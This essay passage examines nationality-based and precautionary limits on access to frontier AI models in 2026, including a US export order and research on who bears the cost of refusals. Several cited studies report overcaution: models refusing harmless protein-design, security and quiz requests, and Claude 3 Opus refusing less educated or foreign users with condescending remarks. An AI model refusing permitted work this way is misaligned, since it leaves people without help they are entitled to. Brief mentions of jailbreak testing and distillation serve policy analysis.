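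OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, it would delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and first give it to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, but in both cases the government influenced who could use a new model first.

The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often, so users everywhere bore part of the burden of the settlement.

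Only the approved US organisations had access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners in the US and abroad. On 1 July, it was still unclear whether anyone in the EU would get it, according to The Decoder.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the least restricted Claude model | Who could use its public version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations; all the named partners were American (Mythos Preview) | There was none |
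| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements; members in more than 15 countries (Mythos Preview) | There was none |
| 9 June | A small group of Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Customers in all countries Anthropic serves (Fable 5) |
| 12 June | Nobody, though some testers kept Mythos Preview | Nobody |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved organisations and their staff (Mythos 5) | Nobody |
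| 1 July | Approved US organisations (Mythos 5) | Customers in all countries Anthropic serves (Fable 5) |
| September | A set of US organisations (Mythos 5.1) | Customers in all countries Anthropic serves (Fable 5.1) |
| November | Vetted organisations, with no stated nationality condition (Mythos 5.2) | Customers in all countries Anthropic serves (Fable 5.2) |

Most users lost little, since they could use Opus 4.8 instead for 18 days. Organisations that needed Mythos itself lost more, and foreign ones waited longer. India's access to US technology changed especially fast. The US capped India's chip purchases in January 2025 and dropped the cap that May. Anthropic admitted Indian organisations to Glasswing on 2 June 2026, and ten days later the US government barred them from Anthropic's newest model.

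### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, relies on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the government's order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion may have overstated the harm, since it was arguing a case and Anthropic's other models were still available. Still, the lawsuit shows how a rule aimed at foreigners can hurt an American employer.

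The main legal question was whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto who types a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside its export rules in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote use under those rules, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

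The government's best reply is that someone can put a huge number of questions to a strong model and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. If enough answers add up to a copy, selling them may amount to handing over the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review weighs this against the rules for ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

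In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review had taken place and that none was required.

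No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped its suit once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, with no criteria for doing so and no right to notice or appeal.

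A second order might also divide people by nationality much more sharply. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the first order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their users were foreign nationals and which of their internal tools called the restricted models. Companies that have done this could cut off only their foreign staff next time.

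### Who can use the strongest models now

By December 2026 a foreign organisation could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programme for security teams or its programme for life scientists, and Anthropic states no nationality condition. Existing Glasswing members, including those outside the US, were to move into the top tier of the security programme. There seems to be no public count of the foreign organisations Anthropic has admitted, so it's hard to say how open the programmes are in practice. In August Anthropic, together with the US government, was still widening direct access to Mythos through Glasswing.

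Anthropic also offers a less direct form of access. Since August, customers on its business plans have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't query Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that an attacker who can get only a patch is much less dangerous. This restores a good part of the lost benefit for a hospital in Lyon, but does little for a French firm that tests other companies' defences by attacking them.

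A handful of partners, including the US government, were due to get the full hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra first, but it is unclear whether any of the other partners were foreign.

### Should a government limit access by nationality?

The US government has good reason to worry about foreign users. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic has also warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities by distillation. A rule that named only China and Russia would be easy to evade through a front company in a friendly country, which is an argument for covering all foreign users. The government can also inspect and prosecute an American company that misuses a model, but it has much less power over a company in Jakarta.

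The US government also has a legal duty to its own citizens. Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and officials would rightly be blamed if they saw a serious danger and did nothing. Anthropic accepts part of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

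These are good arguments for checking who users are and monitoring what they do, but weaker arguments for sorting them by nationality. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, which a developer can look for in an account's activity, and a Canadian who sends forty questions a day isn't distilling a model. The regulation Lutnick cited is about military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

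Whether or not a government may favour its own citizens, the June order probably did little for American security. Many of the foreign organisations in Glasswing maintain software that other countries use, so a flaw they miss can end up in an American power station. The order also interrupted British testers who might have found the next jailbreak before an attacker did. In return, the government got a better classifier and promises of earlier access to new models. It might have got both by asking, since Anthropic had been working with it on testing for nearly two years. Officials who thought the company had dismissed their concerns would disagree.

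### Will access get scarcer?

After Glasswing's launch, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective" for three reasons. Developers would hold back dangerous abilities and crack down on distillation. Computing power was short, so each new customer would take capacity from another. And once the US government controlled access, it would use it as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks. He expected new models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, then to firms that passed strict identity checks, and only months later to everyone else, often through limited products.

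Much of this has happened. The approved list of 26 June was close to Leicht's second stage, and Claude Security is the kind of limited product he had in mind. But Fable 5 came back to the general public after 18 days, not months. His prediction about cost has been less accurate so far. He expected each new frontier model to be more expensive to use than the last, but Mythos 5.2 launched at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $40 per million it writes. Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125 seven months earlier.

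His main proposal is that other countries offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the strongest models. If Washington then tried to cut them off, American companies with billions invested abroad would lobby against it. The guarantee might discourage a cut-off, but it couldn't stop one, because a contract with a French ministry doesn't excuse a company from obeying an American export order.

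Governments have also discussed building their own models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes several of these plans. The European Commission has proposed a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to build what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian in June, but nothing conclusive came of it. India has Sarvam, Southeast Asia has SEA-LION, and Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February.

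The cut-off can't have caused all of this, since Latam-GPT came four months before it. But when allies lost an American model overnight in June, supporters of these projects had a concrete example of what they feared. RUSI doubts that full independence is possible, and Leicht doesn't think middle-sized countries can currently build their own frontier systems.

A cheaper alternative is to use open-weight models from China. Once a company has downloaded one, the US government can't cut off its access. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Users of these models give up some capability, because the best open models are some months behind the frontier. They may also give up most of the safeguards, since the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of BioTIER's hazardous questions.

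## Do the limits fall harder on people with less money or schooling?

Anthropic's biology classifiers apply the same rules to a professor in Boston and a nurse in rural Malawi, regardless of income or schooling. The nurse may still lose more, because she has fewer other places to get an answer, would find it harder to qualify for an exemption, and is less likely to be able to afford the strongest models.

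Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safeguards stop people of different incomes. The closest work, *The AI Gap* (Bassignana and Cercas Curry, 2025), surveyed 1,000 people from a range of social backgrounds about how they used AI and collected 6,482 of their real prompts. People of lower status wrote more concretely and more often greeted and thanked the model, but the paper does not report how often models refused them. The case that limits hurt the poor more therefore rests on reasoning about substitutes, credentials and prices, and on experiments that varied what a model was told about its user.

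### After a refusal

A refusal costs a user either the value of the answer or the price of getting it elsewhere, whichever is smaller. Suppose a rich city hospital and a rural clinic each want to set up a test for a dangerous infection, and good advice on the method is worth $2,000 to each. The hospital can hire a consultant for $500, so the refusal costs it $500. The clinic would have to pay $3,000 to bring someone in, so it goes without and loses the $2,000.

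Another AI model is often the cheapest substitute. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests, some harmless and some not. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78.3% of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.9%. Many laboratories now let a model run a chain of design programs, and one refusal ends the whole chain. Weidener and colleagues suggest sending each step to a model that will do it, which is easier for a laboratory with a software engineer than for a student working alone. Some companies sell this switching as a service. Joseph Perla, who founded one, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. Switching can be less safe, however, because Mistral Large 3 also answered nearly all the requests that every model ought to refuse.

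The cheap substitutes for strong closed models work worst in the languages of poorer countries. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with doctors checking the translations. On multiple-choice and reasoning questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the five closed commercial models averaged between 79% and 84%, while none of the open or specialised medical models got above 60%. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored almost 27 points lower in these three languages than in the six better-resourced ones. Losing access to a strong closed model would therefore hurt a nurse who works in Zulu much more than one who works in German. The gap may be smaller by now, since the test left out the newest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

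### Who can prove who they are

On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites "teams whose legitimate work is affected" to apply for looser safeguards. Individuals can get only the lowest of its three security tiers, and OpenAI's special biology programme takes only institutions that already have a contract. AI companies have a reason to prefer institutions, since an employer can vouch for its staff, discipline them and pay for any damage. But a retired virologist, a student between universities or a two-person charity may be just as honest and have nobody to vouch for them. A refugee may also lack an identity document that the identity-checking software accepts.

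The paperwork takes more time per person for small applicants. Suppose an application takes 20 hours. A firm that registers 75 people, the most Anthropic's middle tier allows, would spend 16 minutes per person, while a freelancer would spend all 20 hours registering only herself.

People without formal credentials might try explaining themselves to the model. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested this with 2,390 requests that students had made while defending computer systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned US competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the student's authorisation (for example, "I'm on the blue team") and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have explained themselves more often when asking for something risky, so the researchers also removed the explanations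 from those requests, and refusals fell to 13.7%.

This count depends on how a refusal is defined, and Campbell and colleagues included vague answers. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the result makes sense, because a model can't check such claims. The result means that honest people who can't get a formal credential gain nothing by telling the truth, and may do worse.

### What the strongest models cost

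VKTR reported that Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it wrote. This was twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Sending 50,000 tokens of papers with a question and getting a 4,000-token answer would cost 70 cents with Fable 5 and 35 cents with Opus 4.8. Ten such questions a day for 20 working days a month would cost $140 with Fable 5 and $70 with Opus 4.8. Many graduate students would notice the difference, but a drug company wouldn't. The Decoder reported that subscribers would get Fable 5 at no extra cost for its first two weeks, then pay for usage credits until Anthropic had enough computing power to include it in subscriptions again.

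Precautionary limits make this worse for anyone whose questions set off a classifier. Anthropic bills for some blocked biology requests. If it charges the full input price, the user above pays 50 cents for the blocked request and 35 cents for the Opus answer, a total of 85 cents instead of 35. She can avoid the extra charge by going straight to Opus, but only if she can predict what the classifier will do. In September Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on the cheaper Opus 5.

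Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur, argued in The Wire that access and price, rather than the cost of complying with AI rules, hold back a start-up in Bengaluru or Pune. He gives no figures on how many firms this affects.

Prices are falling quickly, though. Mythos 5.2 came out in November, priced a fifth lower than Mythos 5 was in June, and an open-weight model answered Joshua Quick's laboratory question well for a few cents. The large developers also offer free versions of their chatbots. India has put more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, on a public portal at about 65 rupees an hour each, according to Kaushal. A research group that needed eight of them to run a large open-weight model would pay about 520 rupees an hour, and no foreign company's classifier would check its questions. Scientists can sometimes get credits, for example through Anthropic's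 grants for work on rare diseases.

People who can afford only small models also run into fewer refusals. Marshall and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, refused 41.1% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, less than half the rate of Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic puts its strictest protections on its most capable models. So poor users more often struggle with inadequate answers than with refusals. This matters little for much everyday use. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* expects strong competition among small models, which are good enough for recipes, general advice and some coding, while the largest stay expensive and in few hands.

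### Does it matter who seems to be asking?

The same rule would burden some people more than others even if models treated all users alike, because people differ in the substitutes they can find, the credentials they hold and the prices they can afford. Some models have also treated users differently. The best-known test is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024). They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3-8B 817 multiple-choice questions on common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. Each question came after a short biography of the supposed user, which varied by schooling, country and whether English was the user's first language. For comparison, each model also answered the questions with no biography.

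Claude refused almost 11% of questions that came with a biography of a less educated foreign user who spoke English as a second language, compared with 3.61% of questions that came with no biography. The other two models tested refused these users no more often than anyone else.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
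| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Claude also withheld answers on nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, weapons and drugs from less educated users and users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions correctly for others. One refusal said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Schooling mattered more than nationality. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranian users but better than its baseline for Chinese users. The other two models showed almost no differences between countries.

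The test exaggerates what happens in practice. Few people give a biography before asking a quiz question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that the model-written biographies they used were caricatures. Models of that period also reacted to details unrelated to the request. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT refused political requests more often from users who said they supported the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, than from Philadelphia Eagles fans.

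There seems to be no published repeat of the 2024 test on the strongest models of 2026. Work on other models suggests that the effect on refusals has shrunk. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on an identity, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, and judge whether texts were offensive. Llama 2-13B refused 87% of the time, while the newer Llama 3.2-3B refused 0.1%. But refusals by Google's Gemma models rose from under 1% to as much as 13%. The experiment also assigned identities to the models rather than to users, and none of the identities concerned income or schooling.

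Evidence that models change the content of their answers is more recent. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models explained mathematics and science problems to imaginary Indian and American students, and all four gave more complex explanations to students from richer families. On questions from an engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations for richer Indian students were 0.43 school grades harder to read. Students facing the same exam have the same use for a full explanation, even if a simpler one may be easier to learn from. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), by Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, varied only the user's Chilean first and last name, and three models changed their wording, tone and content, most consistently in questions about jobs.

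The limits don't always fall harder on people of low status. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that four out of five models were more willing to help a janitor joke about a software engineer than the reverse.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, give a reason to be careful with all of these results. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race and gender through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. The kind of signal affected the answers more than the race it indicated. Shifts in the answers for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but shifts for one race correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds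 of signal. A test that states a user's poor schooling may therefore reveal little about how models treat real people, who show it, if at all, in how they write.

The way people write their prompts makes some difference to the answers they get. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that prompts with richer vocabulary and better organisation got better-written answers, but prompts with better grammar and spelling did not. Another model judged how well the answers were written, not whether they were true.

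None of these experiments tested the biology and security classifiers on today's strongest models. Those classifiers are separate systems and may be less sensitive to who is asking. Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models changed by 27 to 87. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals also carried the same reason code, as one would expect from a filter that treats everyone the same. This evidence is indirect, since the instructions didn't describe a user's schooling or income. If the filter does treat everyone the same, the inequality in Anthropic's biology limits comes mostly from factors outside it.

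### Refusals in other languages

A filter can also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured how often three open models refused harmless questions in dozens of languages, before and after extra safety training. The figures below are the percentages refused in six of those languages.

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama | Llama after extra training |
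|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3 | 6.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Basque | 22.1 | 13.5 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Bengali | 5.2 | 44.3 | 20.8 | 1.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Czech | 7.0 | 47.9 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Dutch | 14.6 | 38.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

Llama refused Amharic speakers five times as often as Dutch speakers, which fits the worry about poor countries, but Olmo showed the opposite pattern. Which languages a model handles badly seems to depend on how its developer trained it, and the last column suggests that developers can remove most of these errors when they try.

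Safety classifiers can have the same fault. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open classifier whose training data was designed to stop it from treating text as more dangerous merely because it isn't in the Latin alphabet. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published Fable's fallback rates by language, so outsiders can't tell whether its classifiers have this problem.

AI models have almost stopped refusing ordinary medical questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 2% of HealMed's open-ended questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused none in any of the three. Safeguards can also be too weak in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports on an exercise in several countries, found safeguards slightly less effective in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks.

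### Who gains from the caution

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends them, as Anthropic does, by comparing them with having no Fable at all. That is a good defense for most customers, rich or poor, but a weak one for a rural health worker whose sessions are mostly about infections and poisons, because the safeguards could trigger in a much larger share of her sessions.

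Poorer people may also gain the most from the protection. In a pandemic, someone who can't work from home and lives far from a hospital with oxygen is more likely to die than a rich person. Suppose the limits cut the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 1 in 10,000, and such a pandemic would kill 2% of poor people and 0.5% of rich people. The limits would then lower a poor person's yearly risk of death by 2 in a million and a rich person's by 0.5 in a million. Most poor people never ask a chatbot about virology, so they would lose almost nothing directly.

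The limits could still harm poor people indirectly, because they would suffer most if the limits slowed work on a tuberculosis vaccine. Nobody knows how much the limits reduce the risk or how much research they delay, so it is unclear whether poor people gain or lose overall. The clearest losers are the scientists and clinicians in poor places who need the restricted answers, since they have less money and fewer colleagues to help them find another way.

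## Is it fair to give some people a capability and refuse it to others?

The law allows a pharmacist to keep morphine and forbids her neighbour to, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the neighbour. So someone who calls limits on AI unfair has to show more than that they burden some people more than others. The critic has to explain what is wrong with the criteria for deciding who gets access.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should narrow as a system's power to do harm grows. Anyone could use a simple learning tool anonymously, while only vetted organisations could use frontier models. By contrast, *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that selective restriction "lacks moral justification", because people increasingly need AI for school, work and health care. That is a good argument against denying people AI altogether,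 but it is much weaker when they keep a capable model and lose only its help with viruses or exploits.

A person who loses the help of a restricted capability may complain that she was judged by her group, or that the rule favoured another country's citizens. She may also think that if she can't have the capability, nobody should.

### Judging people by their group

Developers can't see malice, so they check things like an applicant's employer, qualifications or nationality. The best-known defence of this kind of judgement is *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2003). In the Harvard Magazine interview *Profiling, Good and Bad*, he gives the example of car insurance. When he buys a sports car, he pays for the risks that most sports-car owners take, even though he could prove to the insurer that he doesn't take them. Most people accept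 this, just as they accept a voting age that shuts out a few very mature 12-year-olds. Lawmakers can't monitor every case, so any rule they write will be unjust to somebody.

Schauer defends only generalisations backed by good data, and he thinks that even a statistically sound one must sometimes give way to justice. He also warns that people rely too much on traits that are easy to see. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argues, flight attendants had more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who belonged to a militia and had paid cash for a one-way ticket than a young man from the Middle East, but only the young man was easy to spot. A passport is also easy to check, but it reveals little about how its owner will use an AI system.

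Suppose a developer sorts applicants into two groups of a million people each, with one malicious person in the first group and three in the second. Members of the second group are three times as likely to be malicious, but that is a weaker reason to refuse them access than it sounds, because excluding them would shut out 999,997 honest people to stop three malicious ones.

That could still be right if the 3 could do enough harm. Suppose access is worth $100 a year to each honest person, so excluding either group costs its honest members about $100 million a year. Suppose also that each malicious person with access has a small chance each year of causing a disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, that costs the world $10 trillion.

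| Yearly chance that a malicious user causes the disaster | Expected harm from the first group | Expected harm from the second group | Worth excluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 million | $30 million | Neither group |
| 5 in a million | $50 million | $150 million | Only the second |
| 20 in a million | $200 million | $600 million | Both groups |

Excluding one group and admitting the other makes sense only if the chance lies between about 3.3 and 10 in a million. The developer should admit both groups if the chance is lower and neither if it is higher. Nobody can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic that precisely, so a threefold difference between groups will rarely settle whether to treat them differently. A thousandfold difference might, because the top of the range would then be a thousand times the bottom. Officials may have secret evidence of such a difference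 for a few countries, but there seems to be no published estimate of how often people of any nationality misuse frontier models.

The size of the possible harm matters more than which group a person belongs to. If the disaster were a cyberattack costing $100 million, excluding the second group would be worthwhile only if each malicious member had at least a one in three chance of carrying one out. So it is much easier to defend excluding millions of honest people from the most dangerous biology than from most security work. But the possible harm from that biology is so large that a developer has nearly as much reason to exclude the safer group, so the argument supports refusing almost everyone who hasn't passed an individual check.

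Individual checks also weaken the case for group bans. Schauer remarks that airport guards could search everybody instead of profiling, so the choice is usually between fairness and arriving half an hour earlier, and seldom between fairness and thousands of lives. Suppose a check costs $20 for each member of the second group, or $20 million in all, and catches two of the three malicious people. A ban would stop the third for a further $80 million, which is worthwhile only if that person's chance of causing the disaster is above 8 in a million.

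### What the objectors want instead

Schauer's critics mostly accept that people may use statistics. The American legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects to distinctions that demean people. On her account, a distinction demeans people when someone with power over them treats them as less worthy of concern, whatever the motive. Times Higher Education's *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, a review of her book, describes a hypothetical admissions officer who rejects applicants whose first names begin with D because a study linked that letter to poor grades. The rule is silly, but on Hellman's view it doesn't demean an applicant named David, because it doesn't draw on any history of cruelty.

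By this test, it is harmless to require that a security firm has existed for a year. A ban on Iranian or Chinese scientists is much more suspect, since they have often faced suspicion merely for where they were born. The June 2026 directive covered all foreign nationals, so it is harder to read as an insult to any one of them. But widening a ban to avoid demeaning anyone also shuts out more honest people, and the directive shut out far more than a ban on two countries would have.

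Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, finds the idea of demeaning too vague. He argues that laws limiting marriage to opposite-sex couples ranked gay couples' unions below others but probably didn't imply that gay people were worth less as people. If a law must imply that to count as demeaning, many unjust laws don't qualify. If a milder slight is enough, Hellman's theory no longer rests on a principle that nearly everyone accepts. In a review of his book *Born Free and Equal?*, Hellman (2014) calls this critique insightful.

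Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and gives more weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off. If half of the excluded group are poor and their losses count double, the cost of the ban rises from $100 million to $150 million, and the chance of disaster needed to justify it rises from 3.3 to 5 in a million. But the weighting also applies to the victims of the disaster. Poor people would probably die in greater numbers in a pandemic, so counting their losses double could just as easily strengthen the case for the ban.

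The most useful test for a company writing access rules comes from the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, which argues that respecting people as individuals means respecting them as people who make their own choices. In Eidelson's view, decision-makers may draw inferences from any trait, including race, but they must take seriously the choices by which a person has shown who she is, and remember that she can still decide how to act. An inference from race becomes disrespectful when it leads them to neglect the evidence of her choices.

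Under Eidelson's test, a reviewer may give some weight to the nationality of a Korean engineer who has reported flaws to software makers for ten years, but must also read her record. The test also favours some credentials over others. A public credit for finding a software flaw, which Anthropic accepts from testing firms, reflects what people chose to do. A degree reflects this only partly, because it also depends on what their parents could afford.

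Reading records takes time, and the June directive gave Anthropic almost none. An emergency can excuse a blunt rule for a few days, but it is a poor excuse after several months, when a government could have set up individual checks.

A sensible rule may still wrong some of the people it restricts. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that we fail to treat people as equals when we leave them without a "basic good", something they need to be, and be seen as, equals in their society. The ability to write exploits isn't a basic good for most people. A general AI assistant could become one, as reading has, so a rule that cut off a whole country from every strong model would be much harder to justify than one that withheld a single ability.

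### Favouring one's own citizens

The US government could defend the June directive by arguing that it owes more to Americans than to anyone else, without claiming that foreigners are more dangerous. The British political theorist David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, defends a limited version of this idea. He thinks a group gives its members special duties to each other if the group is valuable in itself, isn't inherently unjust, and couldn't be the kind of group it is without those duties. A family is one example, and Miller thinks a nation is another, because a shared identity helps citizens govern themselves and look after each other.

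The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people owe each other equality only if they share a state. A state imposes its laws on citizens by force and claims to act in their name, so they are both subject to the laws and jointly responsible for them. In return, he argues, the state owes them a just distribution of wealth and opportunity. In his view, people who don't share a state still have to relieve each other's extreme suffering and respect each other's basic rights.

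On Nagel's view, a small security firm in Ohio could ask the US government why a large bank gets Mythos and the firm doesn't. A firm in Lyon would have to ask the French government. But the June directive also covered foreign students in Ohio, who can be arrested for breaking American law, so Nagel's reasons for caring about fellow citizens seem to apply to them too.

Cosmopolitans think that borders have no such basic importance. Nagel himself puts their case well in a passage quoted by Mises Review, calling birth in a poor country "as arbitrary a determinant of one's fate" as birth in a poor family. The American theorist Charles Beitz builds on John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. Beitz argues that economic cooperation now crosses borders, so the people choosing shouldn't know their nationality either (Stanford Encyclopedia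 of Philosophy, *International Distributive Justice*, 2013). Simon Caney, a British theorist, argues that the usual reasons for equal opportunity within a country also apply between countries, so if it is unfair for class or race to decide someone's prospects, it is unfair for citizenship to decide them too.

People choosing under Beitz's conditions might still accept precautionary limits. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a virologist in Boston or a farmer in Malawi would worry about a pandemic either way. But she would have no reason to accept a rule that let a virologist in Boston use the best model and refused it to an equally trustworthy virologist in Malawi.

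The British philosopher Brian Barry objected to Beitz that trade alone doesn't create duties of this kind, since prehistoric peoples traded pots and weapons without forming a single cooperative enterprise. Frontier AI is a harder case for Barry, because American companies train their models on text written all over the world and run them largely on chips made in Taiwan. Barry could reply that the chipmakers were paid and are owed nothing more, but most of the people who wrote the text weren't paid.

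Another criticism of Miller's idea of a nation, from the philosopher Nils Holtug, is that people have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of their compatriots. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* answers that an imagined community need not be imaginary. People can belong to a real community without ever meeting most of its members, and citizens who pay taxes for each other's hospitals belong to at least that kind of community. But this is a better defence of a government favouring its citizens than of a company favouring them. Anthropic sells to customers in many countries and nobody elected it to represent Americans. If it admits American organisations first, it needs another reason, such as the law or the greater ease of checking them.

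Favouring one's own citizens also does more harm to others when very few countries have a capability. Each state can usually provide schools for its own citizens, so nobody suffers much if France favours French pupils. But *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes the market for closed models as a duopoly of the United States and China. If both governments put their own citizens first, most of the world's people have no government able to do the same for them.

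### Withholding a benefit and leaving people in danger

Even Miller limits partiality by separating positive duties to help people from negative duties not to harm them. In his view, a government may give its citizens' interests extra weight when it decides whom to help, but it may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to gain a great deal for its own people. The distinction has wide support. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* notes that even people who think they owe the foreign poor almost no help accept a duty not to harm them.

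Refusing a Brazilian laboratory the best tool for designing drugs denies it help, but leaves it no worse off than if the tool had never existed, unless a rival has it. On Miller's view, the United States could reasonably give American laboratories the tool first, at least for a while.

Refusing a Danish hospital the best tool for finding flaws in its own software may be different, because American companies have also made attacks easier, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. If American models make attackers stronger, and only American defenders get stronger in response, the hospital is worse off than it would have been without the models. It can then complain of harm without having to appeal to American generosity.

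Whether this complaint succeeds depends on how much of the danger the developer created. Chinese open-weight models can find flaws too, so some attackers would have grown stronger anyway. Withholding the model also protects the hospital, since criminals can't use a model that nobody will sell them. So the hospital can't demand that Anthropic give Mythos to everybody, but it can demand that American officials and companies count its safety equally when they decide how to limit the danger.

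*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion because the abilities most worth restricting are often the ones that allied defenders need. It proposes that developers keep access open for national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries, even when they cut off everyone else. That would leave out countries that aren't allies. The duty not to harm people isn't limited to allies, so a clinic in Lagos has as good a claim to protection as one in Lyon, although patches might be enough to protect it.

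Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that Miller also holds nations responsible for harms that result from their collective decisions. An export ban is a collective decision in a way that a company's choice of partners isn't. So Americans in general would share responsibility for any harm the ban did to foreign defenders.

### Refusing everyone

If it is unfair that some people have a capability and others don't, a developer could remove the unfairness by refusing everyone. Something like this happened in June, when Anthropic switched off both models for all its users. That put a bank in Seoul on equal terms with a bank in New York, but it didn't make the Seoul bank's systems any safer.

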